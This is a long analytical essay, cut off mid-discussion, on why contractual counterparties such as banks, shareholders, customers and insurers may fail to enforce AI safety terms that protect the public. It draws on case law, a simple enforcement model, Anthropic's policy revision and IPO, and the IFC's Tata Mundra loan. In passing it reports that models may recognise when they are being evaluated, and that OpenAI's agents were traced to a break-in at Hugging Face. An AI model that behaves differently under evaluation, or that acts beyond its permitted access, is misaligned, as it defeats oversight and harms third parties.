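# Why contractual counterparties may not enforce AI safety terms that protect the public

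## Who holds the contract rights and who bears the risk

Companies that build advanced AI systems sign many contracts with investors, banks, insurers, the firms that rent them computing power, and the businesses and governments that buy their products. Any of these contracts can include a safety term, a clause that requires the developer or a user to do or avoid something to reduce harm to people outside the contract. For example, a bank might lend to a developer on condition that the developer releases no new model until an independent laboratory has tested whether it helps people make biological weapons.

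If an AI developer skips a safety test required by a clause in its loan agreement, the bank can go to court. The people whom a biological attack would kill generally can't, because they didn't sign the agreement and were promised nothing. How much the clause protects the public therefore depends on what the bank decides to do about a breach, and the bank mainly wants its money back.

### Promises and the people outside them

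Lawyers call the party that makes a promise the promisor and the party that receives it the promisee. In the loan above, the developer is the promisor of the testing duty and the bank is the promisee. The bank is also the developer's counterparty, a looser term for the other party to a contract. Under the rule of privity, only the parties may sue on a contract. Courts make an exception for a third-party beneficiary, someone the parties intended to have a right to sue, but most such claims fail. *Contractual Stakeholderism* (Parella, 2022) reports a count by Schwartz and Scott, who found that courts recognised a beneficiary in only 35% of these claims.

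A covenant is a promise about how a party will behave while the contract runs. Loan agreements contain many, such as promises that the borrower will deliver accounts every quarter, keep its debts below a ceiling or, in this case, test its models. When the borrower breaks a covenant, the lender doesn't have to act. It can grant a waiver, which excuses the breach or gives up the right, sometimes for a fee. The two parties can also amend the covenant so that the same conduct is no longer a breach. Neither step ordinarily requires the consent of anyone who didn't sign the contract.

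An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as when a factory pollutes a river that other people drink from. Most of the harm from a catastrophic AI failure would be an externality. A developer and a lender can settle a breach on terms that suit them both, even if that leaves the public worse off.

Parella, a law professor who writes about corporate contracts in general rather than AI, lists five advantages that parties have over outsiders. Parties know about the risk their contract creates, they can refuse it, they can draft terms to manage it, they have legal remedies, and they share in the gains. She grants that parties often predict risks poorly or have little bargaining power. Still, the bank in the example has all five advantages to some degree, and can charge a higher interest rate if the deal looks risky. Of the five, a member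 of the public has at most a small share in the gains, as a user of AI products.

Workers at Wal-Mart's overseas suppliers sued the company for not using its contractual right to inspect their factories. A US appeals court rejected the claim in 2009 because the supply contracts gave Wal-Mart a right to inspect but no duty to do so. On the same reasoning, a bank with a right to demand a developer's test reports would have no duty to read them.

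### Why a company's own safety policy leads people to contracts

The case for putting safety duties into contracts starts with the fact that a developer can rewrite a policy it adopted on its own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in February 2026.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its type, in September 2023. Under its if-then commitments, Anthropic would adopt stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, such as real help with making weapons, and would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) trace how version 3.0 removed the language that implied such a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of its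 competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from recommendations for the whole industry that it won't commit to following alone. Version 3.0 moved security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model into those recommendations.

Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions. If it has a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

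The company's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others carry on, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and said that one company may be unable to build the safeguards needed at the higher levels. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," a remark also reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

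The procedure for changing the policy matters more for enforcement than those reasons do. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of implementing the policy) propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance structure. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences. No outsider has to agree to the changes. Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July 2026. Companies commonly keep this power, since all twelve frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) provide for their own updating.

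Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had irrevocably bound itself, and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong post recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the company was bound in this way. People who relied on these assurances probably had no claim they could enforce in court.

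Critics disagree about how bad this is. Gallagher (2026), in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, complains that nothing stops a company from weakening a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. California's SB 53 closes only part of this gap. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but Anthropic wrote a separate document for that purpose, which Gallagher considers much thinner, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but warmed to it, partly because Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and partly because they had never thought a real pause likely. They prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company won't keep, though they worry that Anthropic will be judging its own performance. Neither account identifies anyone outside the company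 who could have blocked the change.

The old policy had some effect even without an enforcer. Anthropic credits it with pushing staff to build better filters against weapons-related requests, which have been running since May 2025. It is less clear whether a company will keep a promise once doing so becomes very expensive. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warned that voluntary commitments shouldn't be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and pointed to regulation for the long run. A contract is a more modest remedy, but it needs no legislation. If the pause commitment had been a covenant in a loan or investment agreement, Anthropic would have needed another party's consent to remove it.

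Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. This prediction may be too sweeping. But if it is even roughly right, the companies whose signature would be needed to relax a safety commitment might be glad to give it.

### What each counterparty could do, and what it stands to lose

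Contracts vary from deal to deal, but the usual position of the main counterparties is roughly as follows.

| Counterparty | What the developer owes it | What it can do on breach | What it loses if outsiders come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | Information, votes, and any promises in the investment agreement; no repayment | Sue, vote against directors, withhold a later instalment of funding; it can rarely demand its money back | At most the value of its shares |
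| Lender | Interest, repayment and compliance with covenants | Withhold further lending, demand early repayment, seize collateral, sue | Whatever part of the loan the developer can no longer repay |
| Enterprise customer | A working service, and usually duties on security and data | Terminate, withhold fees, sue (often only up to a cap) | The service, the cost of switching, perhaps claims from its own clients |
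| Cloud supplier | Payment for computing capacity, and compliance with rules on its use | Suspend or terminate the service, sue for unpaid fees | Future fees and some reputation |
| Insurer | Premiums, honest disclosure, compliance with the policy's conditions | Refuse a claim, terminate, decline to renew; it seldom sues | The claims that the policy covers, up to its limit |
| Government buyer | The product or service, on the agreed terms | Withhold payment, terminate, sue, bar the developer from later contracts | The service, and part of the public cost of an emergency |

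The insurer's loss follows the outsiders' loss most closely, because the insurer pays when they win a claim against the developer. But it pays only for harm that the policy covers, and only up to the policy's limit. Its main remedy is to refuse the developer's claim, which may leave less money for the victims to collect. When the buyer is a government, the outsiders may be its own citizens, but the agency that signs the contract has its own budget and mission, and public safety may not be part of that mission.

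Shareholders do have something to lose. Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 IPO prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring reputational damage, public backlash and sweeping regulation, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned of lawsuits over harm from its models and of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." But shareholders can lose no more than the price of their shares, a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe on that scale. Ordinary shareholders may also have little influence through their votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as leaving the founders largely in control through a special class of share, and able, together with employees,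 to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Cloud suppliers have a lot of leverage over AI developers, who can't train or run models without computers, but a supplier that cut off a developer would put its own income at risk. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

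### Duties on the developer and limits on the customer

In all the examples so far, the developer makes the safety promise, but in many safety terms the customer makes it. A developer that sells access to a model typically forbids the customer to use it for certain purposes, such as building weapons or breaking into computers. The customer is then the promisor, and the developer is the promisee, with the power to suspend the account or end the contract. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the military's use of its models concerned limits of this kind. Under the company's scaling policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer must also review major contracts for consistency with the policy.

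Which party made the safety promise determines who needs monitoring and who bears the expense of strict enforcement. A bank that enforces a testing covenant has to find out what the developer did internally, and it has little technical insight into that work. A developer that enforces a usage limit can often see what the customer is doing from its own records, at least while the model runs on systems it can monitor, but it loses revenue with every customer it cuts off. People outside the deal have no rights under either clause. A single contract may contain both kinds of promise, with the buyer agreeing to respect usage limits and the developer agreeing to keep the model secure, so each party has a right it can trade.

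### Why silence is hard to read

Suppose a developer with a bank loan releases a model without any independent test, and no lawsuit follows. The lack of a lawsuit could have four quite different explanations, though to a newspaper reader it looks as if the bank failed to enforce its contract.

1. **No term was written.** The loan never contained a testing covenant, perhaps because the bank didn't think of it or accepted a higher interest rate instead. There was nothing to enforce.
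2. **The breach went unseen.** The covenant was there and the developer broke it, but the bank never found out. Even the developer may be slow to learn what its systems have done: OpenAI took about a week in July 2026 to trace a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to its own agents. A covenant that depends on a capability threshold is harder still to police, given Anthropic's trouble in telling whether its models had crossed one.
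3. **The bank waived the breach.** It knew, and let the matter go.
4. **The parties amended the term.** They took the test out of the contract before the release, so no breach occurred at all. This is the nearest contractual equivalent of Anthropic's revision, except that two parties had to agree to it.

A bank or other counterparty may not enforce a safety term because the term is poorly drafted, because the breach goes undetected, or because the counterparty knows of the breach and prefers to excuse it. Better drafting helps with the first problem and outside inspection with the second, but neither does much about the third. The obvious remedy for waivers and amendments is to give someone else a say in them. Telling the cases apart usually requires the contract and related correspondence, and companies keep most of both private.

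A lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that counterparties are passive, because they may have enforced the terms privately. A bank may have threatened to stop lending, for example, and the developer may have run an overdue safety test without telling anyone. The defensible claim is that counterparties may fail to enforce safety terms, not that they always will. A bank might call in a loan because a skipped test suggests careless management, and an insurer might insist on safeguards because it expects to pay the claims. The problem is breaches that do the counterparty little harm but could do outsiders a great deal. How common such breaches are depends on what the counterparty would gain and lose by acting.

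## The counterparty's own reasons to enforce or stay passive

A bank that learns its borrower skipped a safety test has to decide whether a dispute is worthwhile. A dispute would cost the bank money and damage goodwill, while most of the benefit would go to the public. Simple algebra helps show how far the bank's interest can differ from the public's, and what would have to change for the bank to act.

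### The enforcement formula

Let H be the total harm a catastrophe would do, in money, and let Δp be the fall in its probability if the developer keeps the safety term. Keeping the term then prevents an expected harm of Δp·H. The counterparty bears a share s of that harm. Enforcing costs it c, which covers lawyers, experts, management time and any business it loses by picking the fight. A is the award it can expect from a court. A counterparty that looks only to its own interest enforces if

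s·Δp·H + A > c.

Society counts all of the harm, and it also counts G, the developer's cost of complying. It gains from enforcement if

Δp·H > c + G.

The award is missing from society's side of the ledger because it only moves money from the developer to the counterparty.

Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm and the skipped test would have cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The bank would bear $1 billion of that harm, as it would if the developer never repaid a $1 billion loan. Enforcing the term would cost the bank $5 million, running the test would cost the developer $40 million, and a court would award the bank nothing. The bank does nothing because its expected gain from enforcing is only $1 million. Society's expected gain would have been $100 million, at a total cost of $45 million.

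The numbers are illustrative, and the bank's answer changes with them. The results below keep the expected harm fixed at $100 million and the award at zero.

| Share of harm borne (s) | Private gain | Enforcing costs $0.5 million | Enforcing costs $5 million | Enforcing costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 million | Passive | Passive | Passive |
| 1% | $1 million | Enforces | Passive | Passive |
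| 5% | $5 million | Enforces | Indifferent | Passive |
| 10% | $10 million | Enforces | Enforces | Passive |
| 25% | $25 million | Enforces | Enforces | Enforces |

Society gains from enforcement in every cell. When enforcement costs $5 million, the bank acts only if it bears more than 5% of the harm. A bank that bears 1% of the harm acts only if enforcement costs less than $1 million.

The least certain number is Δp, because nobody can say with much confidence how far one test lowers the chance of a catastrophe. If the true figure is 0.01%, the expected harm falls to $10 million and enforcement isn't worth it for either the bank or the public. At 1%, it rises to $1 billion, and the bank's $10 million share is enough to make it sue. With the other numbers fixed, the bank and the public disagree over a wide range, from $45 million to $500 million in expected harm, but above that range the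 bank would also want to enforce.

A counterparty may also enforce a term that costs more than it saves. Suppose a term prevents $20 million of expected harm but costs the developer $40 million to comply with. A counterparty that bears 10% of the harm and can enforce for $1 million would still insist on the term, because enforcement spares it $2 million. Passivity therefore isn't always a failure, and such a term should be removed.

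The developer also bears a share d of the harm, and would run the test without enforcement if d·Δp·H exceeded G. In the example, that would require it to bear more than 40% of the harm, which is why the term needs an enforcer.

### Why the award is usually small

A large enough award, A, would solve the bank's problem, and in the example an expected award of just over $4 million would be enough. But courts normally award expectation damages, which are meant to put the promisee in the position it would have been in if the contract had been performed. These damages measure the promisee's own loss, and a bank whose borrower skipped a test but paid its interest on time has no loss it can prove.

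The standard English illustration is *Beswick v Beswick* (House of Lords, 1967). Peter Beswick handed his coal business to his nephew, who promised to pay him a weekly sum for life and then £5 a week to his widow. After Beswick died, the nephew paid the widow once and stopped. She wasn't a party to the agreement, so she couldn't sue on it in her own name. She could sue as administrator of her husband's estate, which had inherited his rights under the agreement, but most of the judges thought the estate had lost nothing and could claim only nominal damages. The court instead ordered the nephew to pay the widow what he had promised.

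Mrs Beswick could enforce her nephew's promise to pay her because she was the administrator of her late husband's estate, which held his right to sue. If the nephew had been the administrator, nobody would have sued. A bank whose loan agreement requires an AI developer to test its models is closer to an administrator who is a stranger to the widow, since it can enforce the promise but has no personal tie to the people the testing is meant to protect.

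In *Alfred McAlpine Construction v Panatown*, decided by the same court in 2000, Panatown had hired McAlpine to build offices on land owned by another company in Panatown's group, and alleged serious defects. McAlpine replied that Panatown had no loss because it didn't own the building. English courts already recognised an exception under which a party to the contract may sometimes recover what a later or different owner of the property has lost, and must then hand the money over. The judges refused by three votes to two to apply it, because the exception exists to stop a loss from going uncompensated and McAlpine had separately given the landowner a deed that allowed it to sue directly.

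Victims of an AI catastrophe would fit this exception badly. Courts developed it for ships' cargo and buildings, where everyone knows roughly who will own the damaged property. The two dissenting judges in *Panatown* supported a more generous approach. In their view, a promisee who pays for work and doesn't get it suffers its own loss, even if someone else would have benefited from the work, and the cost of putting it right is a fair measure of that loss. For a skipped test, damages could approach the test's $40 million cost, far more than the bank needs. A court might be reluctant to award that sum to a bank that has no access to the model and doesn't intend to test it. American courts also start from the promisee's own loss, though the details vary by state.

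Courts can instead order the promisor to perform, as they did in *Beswick*, usually when money would be an inadequate remedy. They are wary of orders that would need constant supervision, and in 1997 the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket chain keep a loss-making store open for the rest of its lease. A promise not to release a model before a named laboratory has tested it is therefore a better candidate for such an order than a promise to maintain responsible safety practices, because a judge can tell whether the developer has obeyed. The order protects the public more directly than damages do, since it can prevent the release. But the bank receives no money from it, so A is still zero and the bank must still spend $5 million for a benefit to itself of $1 million.

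### Shareholders and what Anthropic told them

Shareholders profit if a developer grows quickly, and limited liability caps their losses, which matters most for the worst outcomes. An investor with $1 billion at stake bears 1% of a $100 billion harm but only 0.1% of a $1 trillion harm. If enforcement lowers the chance of either harm by 0.1 percentage points, the investor's expected gain is $1 million in both cases, while the public's is ten times larger for the $1 trillion harm.

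Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, is an example of this in a company that gives safety unusual prominence. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue over that balance if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, but it gives the affected people no such right.

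Many investors will hold the $2 million in shares needed to sue, but few will have a reason to do so. They would sue on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. If a suit removed a 0.1% chance of an investor losing a $2 million stake, the investor's expected gain would be $2,000.

Votes offer ordinary shareholders little more, because the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote and all holders of ordinary Class A shares together hold the other 49.9% (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). A Los Angeles Times columnist concluded in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders would have no voice in how the company is run, which fairly describes their position in practice on most questions.

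The filing's statements on safety are mostly warnings. The company told investors "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose," a phrase the same columnist quoted. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic called safety work resource-intensive and its returns unclear in a draft that Reuters reviewed in September. In the draft, Anthropic also said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, but it gave no figure for safety spending. It had separately said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July.

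Anthropic warned that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand and financial results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. That risk gives shareholders a reason to care about safety, but only until spending more on it stops protecting the share price. The warning doesn't require Anthropic to run any particular test, and it makes it harder for investors to argue later that the company misled them.

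Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its IPO filing, so as to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus covering those risks. The omission is hardly surprising, since an investor prospectus is meant to inform investors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that Anthropic added more text on AI safety when it amended the filing in November.

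The view that counterparties stay passive is harder to defend for the largest shareholders. Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If a catastrophe took 10% off such a stake, the holder would lose $10 billion, so removing a 0.1% chance of that is worth $10 million. This is more than the $5 million cost of enforcing plus the holder's share of the developer's $40 million compliance cost, which is about $2.8 million for a holding of roughly 7%.

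Their other interests complicate this calculation. Both companies sell Anthropic computing power and, on Mowshowitz's reading, hold non-voting shares in it. Their existing sales are fairly safe, because Anthropic has agreed to pay for most of that capacity whether or not it uses it, but forcing a delay would put the next contract at risk. The overlap between owners and suppliers is also growing, since six suppliers, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement alongside the listing. A delay to a major model could also cost Anthropic billions, and 7% of that loss would far exceed the $10 million.

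### Would funders tolerate an expensive safety commitment?

Hermle and Leicht expect funders to push against costly safety commitments, not just fail to enforce them. Gallagher quotes their prediction that scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient." They argue that even a company that starts out motivated by safety has to behave like a profit maximiser to keep its access to capital and computing power. In the formula, a funder's c then includes its share of G and of any growth the developer gives up, which for an expensive commitment would be much larger than the legal fees.

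Anthropic's listing is weak evidence either way. Investors put in $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), after reading that the product might be catastrophic and that safety competes with other spending. They evidently tolerate a safety mission, but Anthropic hadn't asked them to accept a costly pause, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown.

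On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to train and release its systems. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He argued that the new money strengthened the company's resolve. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and can disappoint its funders for a while. But it has also committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year, and it needs rising revenue to pay for them. Amodei's promise also gave the company's counterparties no right to enforce it.

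### Lenders and customers

A lender has less reason than a shareholder to want the developer to take risks. It earns the same interest however well the developer does, so it loses nothing from a delayed release as long as the developer can still pay. It might therefore enforce a term that guards against an accident that could bankrupt the developer.

But lenders worry about default, and a developer can default without any accident. Anthropic warned in its filing that slow growth could raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, because much of its revenue depends on usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, NDTV Profit reports. A lender that takes this warning seriously may prefer the new model to go on sale. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to Mowshowitz, so default is a real concern. He also observes that the stock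 and the bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Lenders cannot charge for that outcome and, as lenders, have no reason to spend money preventing it.

Collateral and a large cash reserve further reduce the lender's share of any loss, because the developer can absorb a big claim before the lender loses anything. Lenders have more at stake if the law makes them liable for harm a borrower causes, as it has sometimes done with pollution.

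Business customers usually bargain over terms that affect them directly, such as whether the developer may train on their data, who owns the output, and who pays if the output infringes a copyright. Microsoft promised in September 2023 to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims, and OpenAI made a similar promise two months later. These indemnities cover claims against the customer but don't compensate people harmed by someone else's misuse of the same model.

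A customer bears only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe. If losing the service would cost a firm $50 million, its share of a $100 billion harm is 0.05% and its expected gain from enforcement is $50,000. That is too little to justify suing. Switching to a competitor may cost little enough to be worthwhile. The developer would notice if many customers left together, but one departure does little to get the test done.

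Customers have a reason to press for safety where failures embarrass them. Tsoy (2026) models this pressure mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency, not the provider, suffers the reputational damage or the fine. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it separately over the access fee, adds its own safety training, and competes for consumers. More training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The provider's training helps every firm, though it fits a firm's particular task less well than training on the firm's own data would.

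In Tsoy's model, the provider bears none of the losses but still invests in safety because it can charge a higher fee for a safer AI model. It tends to invest too little, though, because it captures only part of the value it creates. Under flat subscription fees, that share equals its bargaining power φ (between 0 and 1). As long as the firms still do some training themselves, the provider invests a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, where ρ measures how well the provider's training carries over to the firms' tasks. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider invests a quarter of that level. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more investment, but they don't because they bargain one at a time.

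The firms generally invest more than would maximise industry profit, because each wants an advantage over its rivals. The model therefore does produce market pressure for safety, at least for errors that fall on paying customers. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. The model also assumes that firms are identical and that the technology doesn't let one of them drive out the rest, and it is theoretical, with no data from actual contracts. Its most useful lesson for safety terms is about customers' incentives. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't invent refund rules, but it has almost no commercial reason to pay for a test of whether the underlying model helps with bioweapons.

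### Free-riding and breaches that are hard to see

The collective problem among Tsoy's firms also arises among the holders of a safety term. Suppose twenty banks share a loan and each would bear 1% of the harm. An enforcement action would cost $5 million and gain them $20 million in total, or $1 million each. A bank acting alone would pay $5 million to gain $1 million, while the other nineteen would benefit for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to act. If they split the cost equally, each would pay only $250,000 for its $1 million gain.

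Lenders often write a solution to this problem into the loan. An agent bank acts for the group on the instructions of a majority. Bonds usually have a trustee, which can act if the holders of a large enough share, often a quarter, ask it to and agree to cover its costs. Somebody still has to organise the vote, though, and the majority that can order enforcement can normally also excuse the breach for everyone. The developer's lenders have no such arrangement with its customers and cloud suppliers, and each may assume that one of the others is checking.

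Checking for a breach is expensive because the counterparty has to pay before it knows whether there is one. Suppose a bank bears 10% of the harm and would gain a net $5 million by enforcing the covenant against a known breach. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance of a breach this year, a perfect inspection is worth $500,000 to it. If the inspection costs $1 million, the bank won't commission one, so it doesn't monitor a covenant it would have enforced. A bank that bears 1% of the harm wouldn't act even on a known breach, so it has no reason to check.

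Covenants tied to a capability threshold are also hard to enforce because the developer may not know when a model has crossed it. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which limits how well the company can assess their safety, and that unexpected abilities may go unnoticed until after release.

Even when the facts are known, the parties can disagree about whether they amount to a breach. Gallagher gives the example of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework appeared to require safeguards for models with that rating against misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, an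 ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. A bank trying to enforce a covenant with the same wording would have faced an expensive dispute over its meaning.

The developer also has a reason not to find the fact that triggers its duty. Karnofsky said the old version of Anthropic's policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," though he doesn't believe this led the company to make unreasonable judgments. A loan covenant with the same kind of trigger would create the same pressure, and the bank would rely on the developer's measurements.

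### Reasons a counterparty might act anyway

The best economic argument against expecting passivity concerns universal owners, investors so large and diversified that they own part of the whole economy. A pension fund that holds shares in nearly every listed company has a financial reason to care about the harm any one of them causes, because much of that harm will fall on other companies it owns. Index funds are the clearest example because they have to hold whatever is in the index. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index 15 trading days after its listing.

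Suppose such a fund owns 5% of every listed company and half of the $100 billion harm falls on those companies. The fund bears 2.5% of the harm, so enforcing is worth $2.5 million to it in expectation, still less than the $5 million cost. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected gain rises to $25 million and the fund should act. Unlike the lender's loss, the universal owner's loss keeps growing with the harm, at least until markets stop functioning. This is a serious reason to expect somebody to care about very large risks.

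Several things make such a fund less likely to enforce. The fund also owns the chipmakers and cloud companies that profit from rapid AI development, so a slowdown costs it money elsewhere in its portfolio. Deaths and suffering affect its returns only so far as they reduce profits. Its managers collect only a small fraction of what they save for their clients. A manager paid 0.05% of assets a year would earn an extra $12,500 a year from preserving $25 million of value. At Anthropic, the fund would have to persuade the founders because it couldn't outvote them. It would also have only a shareholder's rights, and the testing covenant might be in a loan agreement to which it isn't a party.

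Reputation can be a stronger motive, depending on when the loss would arrive. If a bank fears only the disgrace that would follow an actual catastrophe, it should weight that loss by the same 0.1%. Enforcement falls $4 million short in the base example, so the bank would have to expect $4 billion of extra reputational damage to close the gap. If clients would punish the bank as soon as they learned that it had ignored a breach, a loss of $4 million would be enough. Publicity about breaches would therefore motivate a bank far more than the remote prospect of a disaster. But most loan agreements and the letters about them are private, so clients seldom learn of breaches. Anthropic has also warned that an incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry, which means that part of the reputational risk comes from companies whose conduct the bank has no contractual right to control.

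Some investors want the technology to be safe. If an investor values each dollar of harm to other people at w dollars of its own money, its effective share of the harm rises from s to roughly s + w. In the base example, the investor would enforce the term if w were a little over 0.04. Someone who would give up five cents to spare strangers a dollar of harm would therefore enforce it, and that doesn't seem like extreme altruism. Of the three motives, this one most easily changes the investor's decision, and it doesn't depend on publicity or on the size of the investor's portfolio.

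It is hard to make such a person the promisee and keep them in that position. An investor with a mission may hold too small a stake to negotiate a covenant, or may sell to someone who doesn't share the mission. A professional manager may owe clients a duty to put returns first. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a version of the altruistic enforcer. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and its special share carries no right to profits. The trust's power is to elect four of the seven directors, and even a director who favours safety has to weigh it against the shareholders' returns.

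## How lenders, owners and business partners have behaved

A development bank is closer to an altruistic enforcer than a commercial bank is. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, lends to companies in developing countries, and its policies require borrowers to protect people who live near the projects it finances. In 2008 it lent $450 million on those terms for a coal-fired power plant in India. Nearby villagers say the plant ruined their fishing and farming. The IFC's own ombudsman found that the IFC had supervised the loan badly, and the villagers spent seven years trying to sue the IFC in the United States.

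One loan can't show how lenders usually behave, and people know about this one because it went wrong. But the audit and the lawsuit make it unusually easy to see what the lender knew and did.

### The loan for the Tata Mundra power plant

Coastal Gujarat Power, a subsidiary of the Indian company Tata Power, built the 4,150-megawatt plant near the port of Mundra in Gujarat and sells electricity to five Indian states under a 25-year contract. The IFC covered about 11% of the estimated $4.14 billion cost. According to the first ruling in the lawsuit, *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016), the IFC recognised early on that the plant carried significant and possibly irreversible risks. Before closing the deal, the IFC and the company drew up an action plan to manage those risks and wrote it into the loan agreement,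 together with the IFC's general environmental and social standards.

The company had therefore promised the IFC that it would meet the environmental duties, and the villagers were not parties to that promise. The IFC had real power over the company because it kept a supervisory role and could withdraw its financial support, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2017). The court also found that the IFC took no steps to force the company to comply.

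### Nine visits and little pressure

In June 2011 an association of fishworkers complained to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), an independent office that investigates the IFC's conduct. The association represented families from the Wagher community, a Muslim minority, who spend eight or nine months a year in fishing camps on the shore. The plant takes in seawater for cooling through one channel and discharges it through another, and both cut across land near the camps. The families said the project had displaced them, blocked their way to where they dry fish, polluted the air and reduced the catch.

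CAO's audit (2013) upheld key parts of the complaint. Nobody had collected baseline data on the seasonal families, so neither the company nor the IFC could tell how the plant would affect them. The IFC reviewed the project less thoroughly before lending than the risk required, and it failed to deal with compliance problems during construction.

IFC staff made at least nine supervision visits, more than its procedures required, and an outside consultant sent it quarterly and annual reports. But the IFC completed four annual reviews between January 2010 and January 2013, and it made a request of the company only in the first, for more information. CAO attributed this to the team's confidence in the company and its belief that the project was going well. The team therefore didn't treat the families' complaints as possible breaches.

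CAO found that the company's commitments were difficult to monitor because no single document set out what the company had to achieve and how to measure its progress. In its report for 2009–10, the consultant had also called most of the environmental management plan too generic to implement or track.

The dispute over air quality shows how much room the lender had to interpret the loan's terms. The loan agreement required the company to follow 1998 World Bank guidelines, which bar a large new power plant from adding to total emissions of particulates or sulphur dioxide where the air is already poor. The IFC told CAO that it had preferred to apply newer, more general guidelines, and that the data available before the loan didn't show air pollution above Indian limits. CAO replied that the agreement required compliance with both sets of guidelines, and that the company's consultant had reported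 since at least May 2009 that air pollution exceeded both Indian and IFC standards.

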